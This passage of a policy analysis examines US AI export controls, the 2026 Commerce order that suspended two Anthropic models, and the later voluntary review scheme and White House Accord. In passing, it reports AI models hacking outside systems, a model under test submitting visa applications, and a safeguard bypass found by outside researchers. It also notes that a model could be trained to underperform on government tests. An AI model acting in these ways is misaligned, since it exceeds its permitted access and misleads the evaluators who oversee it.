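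The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS issues the licences, but those two bodies decided what the licences should require, so anyone who hopes to add safety terms may need to persuade them rather than BIS.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps another rule, on companies affiliated with businesses on the bureau's restricted lists, on hold until 10 January 2027.

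Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would change the system again:

- The Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would make exporters report signs of diversion.
- The GAIN AI Act would give American customers priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern. The H200 rule already contains a milder version of this idea.
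- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block some chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales.
- The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote use.

Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced. The bills cover where chips go and who uses them, not how developers test their models. A separate bill on data-centre construction would ban chip exports to countries without AI safety laws.

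### What the conditions cover

| Policy | Location and ownership | Physical and cyber security | Customer checks | Investment or payment | Model safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated data centres, 2024 | Vetted sites; host-government assurances | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Country caps; limits on computing power abroad | Yes, plus a control on model weights | Yes, for validated data centres | None | None |
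| Gulf approvals, 2025 | Named companies | Yes, but full terms unpublished | Protection against diversion | Matching investment in the United States | None published |
| China revenue deals, 2025 | Approved buyers in China | None announced | Sales subject to licence | 15 percent, then 25 percent | None |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Cap on exports; American orders first | Site security; limits on transferring weights | Yes, including remote users | None in the rule; separate 25 percent tariff | None |
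| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Customer's headquarters and parent company; five added countries | None among the main terms | Yes | None | None |

No published condition concerns model safety, and none requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards or delay a release. The security conditions come closest, because protecting weights from theft is part of a developer's safety practice. But preventing theft does not make a model less dangerous when paying customers use it.

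Officials justified the November 2026 rule partly by the risk that advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The rule restricts companies' access to computing power based on who owns them, so an American developer could train an equally dangerous model in the same data centre without breaking it.

### Adding safety terms

The argument for safety terms starts from the premise that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues defend this premise in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on the grounds that large data centres can be detected, chips can be counted, suppliers can exclude buyers, and only a few companies make the most advanced hardware. Egan makes a similar point and argues that the country supplying the world's computing power will have leverage over the rules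 for its use. Her recommendations for Gulf data centres concern security and preserving the American lead. She also wants international bodies to strengthen data-centre security and risk management, but doesn't propose a safety test for every model.

Someone would have to enforce a licence's safety conditions inside the data centre. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records, verify what customers say about large training runs, and cut off customers that break the rules. These companies already know who their largest customers are and roughly how much computing power each uses.

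A licence could, for example, forbid the operator to host any training run above 10^26 operations unless the developer had arranged outside tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The operator would put the requirement in its contract, and the developer would send the operator a certificate before training finished or before offering the model to customers. BIS would not have to inspect the model. The H200 rule already relies on certificates, independent laboratories and duties that continue after delivery. BIS can also distinguish between uses of the same chip, as the November rule does by exempting computing power for recommendation systems at online shops and social media companies.

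A laboratory can measure an H200's processing performance and compare it with a number in the regulations, but people still disagree about which tests to run on a frontier model and what result should stop a release. BIS would therefore have to choose a standard or accept the developer's. It could avoid setting a pass mark by starting with a more modest condition, such as requiring a developer to run specified tests and give the results to the government. That requirement would be easier to defend as an export condition if the tests concerned military or weapons uses.

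The greater problem is that a developer could avoid a safety condition on chips used abroad by moving the training run to Texas. Egan wants the United States and its closest allies to keep the most advanced training on their own territory. If that policy succeeds, many licensed data centres will mainly run finished models for customers. A licence could still require safeguards on those models or reports of serious incidents, but it would come too late to affect their training.

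Diversion also weakens safety terms, because someone who smuggles chips past the licensing system won't carry out the tests that a licence requires. Egan reports that smuggling has already given China access to advanced chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in enforcement that may have let overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips without licences. Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed, but BIS confirmed in May 2026 that such sales required a licence. House Democrats have since asked for records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

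This is a good argument for better enforcement, but it doesn't undermine the case for applying safety terms to companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, which operate openly and have too much to lose from smuggling. Those terms would not reach the buyers that the government worries about most.

William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, doubts that controls can ever be set at the right level. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that strict controls cut the revenue American companies need for their next products and encourage other countries to develop substitutes. He cites night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption as earlier examples. Loose controls let the technology reach China and Russia. Each added condition, even a sensible one, makes the American product a little less attractive.

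American officials can't use the promise of an export licence to change what foreign companies do if those companies' government doesn't want them to buy the chips. After Washington allowed limited sales of the H200 to China, Beijing discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying it, although it was better than the domestic chips available, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. Beijing wanted to create demand for Chinese chips.

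Graylin and Rosenwasser also think that controls are reducing American influence over AI models. They report that on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to different models, Chinese models with downloadable weights rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. Singapore's national model and one from the UAE build on Qwen, a Chinese family of models. A country that builds on Qwen has less need to accept an American developer's safety rules.

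The OpenRouter figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from one service and because the Chinese models, which are cheap and which anyone can download, might have spread without any export controls. Still, the risk of losing customers is a reason to keep safety terms few and predictable. That risk comes mostly from foreign buyers, who might turn to Chinese chips or models. A testing requirement in Abu Dhabi is unlikely to make OpenAI do either. OpenAI would more likely compare the cost of the tests with the cost of finding another gigawatt of capacity in the United States.

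## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, taking them offline for 18 days. Before Commerce lifted the order, Anthropic added a safeguard and promised to work with the government on future releases. Licences for AI chips, by contrast, don't restrict how a developer tests or releases its models.

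The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are versions of the same underlying model, and Anthropic released both on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. When a user asked about certain subjects in cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its models in cyber defence. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme by early June.

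Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the US government among the testers who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

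### From release to shutdown

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He said the company needed a licence to export either model to any country or give any foreign person access to it, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the licence requirement. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane, which later represented a customer suing over the order, writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

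Lutnick cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, but he gave no facts to support it. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and that the government had learned of their report.

The order allowed Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because a French student in Chicago also counted as a foreign person. An order against Chinese and Russian nationals alone would have created the same problem. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening and kept its other models running.

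The shutdown also affected people whose work the US government had reason to support. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees could also exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

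### Back online in two stages

On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, and the two sides then talked almost daily. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. Chief executive Dario Amodei largely stayed out of the talks, which reduced friction, according to Wingrove and Metz's sources. Relations had been bad since early in the year, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

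On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could give Mythos 5, without a licence, to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

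Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. This was probably because Mythos 5 had few enough users for the government to approve them by name. Export controls normally concern foreign buyers, but in practice Commerce was choosing which American organisations could have the model. On the same day, OpenAI limited the release of its own new model at the government's request.

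Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he wrote on X that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. When it announced this, it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing members would get Mythos 5, although the law no longer required this.

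### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's 26 June letter mentioned one promise, that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. His 30 June letter listed three, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
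- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered Anthropic no hearing or appeal, and that the detailed terms remain undisclosed.

An exporter that breaks a condition of a chip licence breaks the law and can face penalties. Commerce dropped the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic's promises are apparently not licence conditions, and the threat of another letter is the main thing holding the company to them. That threat also extends the government's influence to models that Anthropic hasn't built yet.

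Anthropic said in its own announcement that it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It said the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. For future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic promised the government early access to the models and their safeguards, and staff to help the testers. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to set aside computing power and staff for joint research.

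Some of this was already under way, since Anthropic had worked with the government for nearly two years on testing models before release. The classifier is the clearest change the order produced. Whether it made the public much safer depends on how dangerous the flaw was, which the two sides dispute.

Anthropic has also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating bypasses. The draft rates a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. A company and the government could then use the same four criteria to argue about a bypass before anyone withdrew a model.

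Outsiders cannot easily tell which changes officials asked for. In August, five senators wrote to ask the administration what legal authority it had to request changes to a model while raising the prospect of an export control, and how officials record such requests (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). An ordinary licence with written conditions would have left a clearer record.

### Two accounts of the flaw

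Rozenshtein summarises a detailed version of the government's case given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, which he said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and Anthropic refused. He presented the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Politico also reported that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

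Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding over a narrow flaw. It said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later reproduced the most serious result in Amazon's report and got the same result from every other model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5. It conceded that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, and argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would therefore stop all new releases.

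Both accounts could be largely true. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw Fable 5 because it thought the flaw was trivial. The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the flaw was, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department (S&P Global, 2026). Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, Commerce needs to explain what it knew that justified such a drastic order.

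The dispute also concerns what should justify control. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer separates two approaches in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026). Under an incremental-risk approach, the government asks whether a model lets an adversary do something that existing tools don't. Under a capability-based approach, a sensitive ability is enough to justify control, even if existing tools also have it. Anthropic's defence is an incremental-risk argument. Hoefer takes the capability-based approach seriously because a government cannot recall an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that the ability is new may mean acting too late. He also expects agencies to drift towards this approach because it would be easier to administer.

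A capability-based approach would make Anthropic's comparisons irrelevant, but it would require Commerce to restrict the other models that produced the same results. Rozenshtein wrote in mid-June that the government reportedly had no plans to do so. A month after Anthropic restored Fable 5, the senators were still asking how the administration would consistently treat developers with comparable models.

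Officials may also have worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Semafor reported that they feared Anthropic had given the model to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. According to another report, which Hoefer notes had a single source, a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this. Evidence of Chinese access would fit the legal ground in Lutnick's letter much better than a flaw in Fable's safeguards does.

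### The powers Lutnick cited

Early commentators had to guess at the order's legal basis because the government had not published the letter imposing it. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and the most useful legal accounts, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, draw on its text. Lutnick issued the order as an is-informed letter, relying on a section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) together with a section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

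Commerce has fairly regularly used "is-informed" letters, which put a licence requirement on a single company, for chips and chip-making equipment bound for particular customers in China. It has often followed them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world rather than naming particular customers.

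The regulation he cited, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, is much narrower. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve or reach military intelligence in certain countries. PocketLaw's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists these as Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two further groups of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm knows of no precedent for using this ground to cover every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

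The government's best argument is that a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Canada. That would justify careful checks on Canadian customers, but it is a weak reason to ban them all. A ban that broad also doesn't fit the licensing procedure, because BIS requires applicants under this section to include everything they know about the military-intelligence user. Anthropic could have provided this information for a suspected front company, but not for a hospital in Toronto.

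Lutnick's other authority was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It also allows interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required for export" (FindLaw's text), which supports the use of a letter. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

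However, the section applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires the President to run a regular process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to identify such technologies (CustomsMobile, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*). The process must include a public comment period. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the required interagency and public notice process before it controlled the two models (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

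Section 4817(b)(1) gives the order little support if no one had identified these models, or a category that includes them. Commerce could argue that interim controls exist for threats too urgent for a long identification process, but Congress provided for them as a quick way to restrict technologies that the process has identified.

According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending a model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, or transferring it within a foreign country. Anthropic also needed a licence to release a model to a foreign person inside the United States, which would be a deemed export.

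Under the deemed export rule, the need for a licence ordinarily depends on the person's home country. Lutnick's letter required a licence for every destination, so the requirement applied to people of every nationality except Americans and US permanent residents. The deemed export rule covers only the release of "technology" or source code, so the order applied to foreigners in the United States only if using Fable 5 amounts to a release of one of these.

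### Weights, outputs or access

Before the letter's text was public, Rozenshtein set out three readings of what the government might be controlling. The easiest reading to defend is that it is controlling the model weights, because whoever holds them can run the model. The Harvard Law Review essay also concludes that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology. A licence requirement for sending the weights to a foreign server, or for letting a foreign engineer handle them, would look much like older export controls.

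A control on weights would not have forced Anthropic to cut off its customers, though, because they never receive the weights. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time Commerce has treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any such item. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before models like these existed.

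Another possibility is that Commerce wanted to control dangerous outputs. If a model explains how to build a controlled hacking tool, its answer could count as "technology" because it contains information needed to develop that tool. This reading avoids the question of whether anything was released, since the user plainly receives the answer. It is also the closest to what officials said they feared.

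Harvard Law Review's essay notes that Lutnick's letter did not mention outputs. He restricted whole models, including their harmless answers. A control on outputs would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards failed so badly that the company could not separate dangerous answers from ordinary ones. On the public evidence, the safeguards did not fail that badly. The essay adds that the dangerous outputs did not exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

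To force Anthropic to cut off ordinary foreign customers, Commerce needed the broadest reading, that any use of the model is an export. Mayer Brown concludes that the letter does treat remote access as a release. For more than a decade BIS had taken a different view of cloud services. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions:

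- In 2009 BIS decided that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to create data and sends the data abroad.
- In 2011 it decided that such a company does not need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data.
- In 2014 it decided that letting people use software in the cloud is not an export of the software if they don't download it.

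The 2014 opinion is the most relevant, because people use Fable 5 without downloading it. The other two are about customers' data, whereas Anthropic owns the model and the model generates the answers. The law firm cautions that all three opinions depend on their facts, so Commerce could argue that a frontier model is different. But companies across the industry have relied on the opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. A court would want to know why the agency had changed its position without announcing it.

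In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that a release must reveal the underlying technology. Someone who chats with Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights or design. Commerce could respond that answers reveal a model indirectly through distillation, in which a rival collects a large number of answers and uses them to train its own model. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

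Harvard Law Review's essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. An expert can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of effort, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code. If the chance of reconstruction doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should do so for a chatbot. The analogy is good but imperfect. Distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code, and Congress might reasonably want to control it.

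Congress has considered the wider question. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would let BIS require licences when foreign persons use controlled items over a network. In the debate, recorded in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said existing controls on physical exports "do not apply to remote access of items". A companion bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. On 25 June, nearly two weeks after the order, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to close the loophole.

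The House vote on the Remote Access Security Act reasonably suggests that BIS did not already have this power, but courts tend to give little weight to bills that haven't become law, and Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority. The bill's sponsors were also concerned with Chinese companies renting chips, not with people using chatbots.

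The bill's wording is broad enough to cover both. It would give Commerce the authority over remote access that it seems to have lacked in June, though the government would still have to show that a model is a controlled item. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power doesn't resolve the issue, because it ties the licence requirement to the chips.

Commerce had good reason to worry about hostile governments using these models, and a narrower order on weights or particular buyers would have had a decent legal basis. The order it issued lacked one because it depended on a court accepting that a model is "technology", that a conversation with it is a "release", and that a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries can apply worldwide.

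### No interagency review and no court ruling

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. Its platform was built on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working from Canada. The company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It argued that the order exceeded ECRA and other statutes, and that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials, which American sanctions law protects from some restrictions.

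Commerce lifted the order a week later. Legion then dropped the suit, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Ending the order early helped the government by keeping its legal theory out of court.

Anthropic did not join the case, although it had sued over the Pentagon's designation in March. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion in May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). That is almost $130 million a day. Most of it was probably safe while the other models stayed online, but the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A lawsuit might have taken months and damaged the talks, while the new classifier took about two weeks.

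The State, Defense and Energy departments did not formally review the order, as Kessler confirmed at a House hearing in July. He said that the law did not require them to, and distinguished is-informed letters from licence applications, which those departments do review. His answer is fair for section 744.22(b), but it does not address section 4817, in which Congress asked for an interagency process to identify the technology in the first place.

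Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a review scheme that is supposed to be voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers now know BIS can restrict who gets their models if they stay out of the scheme.

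## How other developers and the voluntary review scheme responded

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government. The executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set the scheme up. The Anthropic order was aimed at one company, but every other developer could see from it what could happen if talks with officials went badly.

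### Executive Order 14409

The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", a category that depends on how well a model can hack. The agencies had to develop classified tests of that ability and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting the White House's National Cyber Director and several other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

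A developer that takes part can ask officials whether the scheme covers its unfinished model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model. The order doesn't limit how long they may have it before its public release, so the whole process could take much longer than a month. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days for the government's review, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

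Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause applies only to the review scheme, so it does not ban licensing under other powers, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. Although developers were free to decline the review, Commerce could therefore still use export controls against a released model without contradicting the order.

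### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next developer with a major model to release. In late June the White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Chief executive Sam Altman discussed the model on 24 June with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

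The next day Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

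In public, OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI also described the process as sharing names and receiving feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The difference between feedback and approval would matter only if OpenAI had been willing to serve a customer that officials objected to.

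CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had approval to release the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that he did not say what the changes were.

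The request changed when OpenAI released the model and who got it first, but it is harder to tell whether it made the model safer. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attempts to break the model's safeguards, and Altman's changes could be anything from a new safeguard to a different customer list.

The White House denies that it approved the release. An official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official described the tests and meetings as voluntary and pointed to the June executive order. OpenAI, however, said it had received a green light from government leaders. The official was right that no statute requires permission, but that doesn't establish what would have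 happened if OpenAI had gone ahead without it.

### A framework that only participants can read

The White House finished the rules for its review scheme by the August deadline and went through them with companies on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those present, according to Fortune reporter Forlini (2026). The companies agreed to the arrangement, but the administration decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, and that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be.

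Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that, according to people briefed on the meetings, the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly places no restriction on them after release. Hoefer, the lobbyist who wrote about the Anthropic order, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme was never going to suit Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

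A voluntary American review won't attract Chinese laboratories. Its reported definition also leaves out American open models, which are the hardest to deal with if officials find a problem, because a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. A developer could in theory avoid review by publishing its weights, but few would do this with a leading model, because competitors could then sell access to it.

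The secrecy is a problem for smaller companies because a start-up approaching the threshold can't prepare for a test it knows nothing about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large developers have read the rules, while officials left most open-source developers out of the preview. On 9 September a group of AI policy advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

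The non-profit Protect Democracy Project used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners and the scheme's legal basis. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The government's list of those records includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The exemptions it claimed for that document include Exemption 1, which protects classified information. Yet in August The Next Web had reported that the tests and the threshold were classified but the framework itself was not.

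The government may have good reasons to keep its hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to underperform on them and attackers could learn which abilities worry officials most. Those reasons don't justify hiding the deadlines, the grounds for choosing a trusted partner, or what a developer can do if it disagrees with a decision.

### The White House Accord

The next agreement followed a series of AI safety failures, including cases in which OpenAI's models hacked outside systems. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, under the one-page document, each company is to have four layers of checks, some carried out by outside evaluators and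 independent board members.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, although it mentions possible future laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start". David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, follows up on the accord. Its first action came in October, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). After June, developers could easily guess one way the government might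 enforce that warning.

The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the signatories on 3 December. Each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

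These commitments deal with safety much more directly than any published condition on a chip licence. The White House said the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments' value will depend on what the auditors may inspect and whether anyone outside the company sees the results, because a company could meet every deadline by hiring a friendly auditor and writing weak standards.

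### Export and data-centre favours

There is no public evidence that officials offered export licences or data-centre approvals in return for joining the review scheme or signing the accord. Accounts of the GPT-5.6 talks describe testing, customer lists and meetings, and reports on the accord mention no such reward.

The government did have suitable incentives to offer. Under the American AI exports programme, which Trump created in July 2025 to sell packages of American AI to allies, selected companies get faster export licence reviews and priority for federal credit, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the Anthropic order showed that the strategy behind the programme no longer mattered to the government's decision makers.

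The list of signatories doesn't settle the matter either. Nvidia depends heavily on export licences and signed, although it is better known for chips than for frontier models. Microsoft also needs licences for its data centres in the Gulf, but is not one of the six signatories. A private promise is possible, particularly while the framework is secret, but it would be wrong to assume one.

### How much the Anthropic order explains

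OpenAI never said publicly that it limited GPT-5.6 for fear of an export order. It called its cooperation voluntary and said a limited preview was the "strongest path to broader availability". It also said it was combining stronger safeguards with a phased release because tests can't capture every way people might use a model. But in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Altman announced the preview as "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. So OpenAI's own safety concerns probably don't explain the delay.

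The government has been more open about the connection. In July, Kessler told Congress that developers now know what BIS can do if they stay out of the scheme. His remark is good evidence that at least one senior official saw the Anthropic order as a warning to others, though he made it after OpenAI had already agreed.

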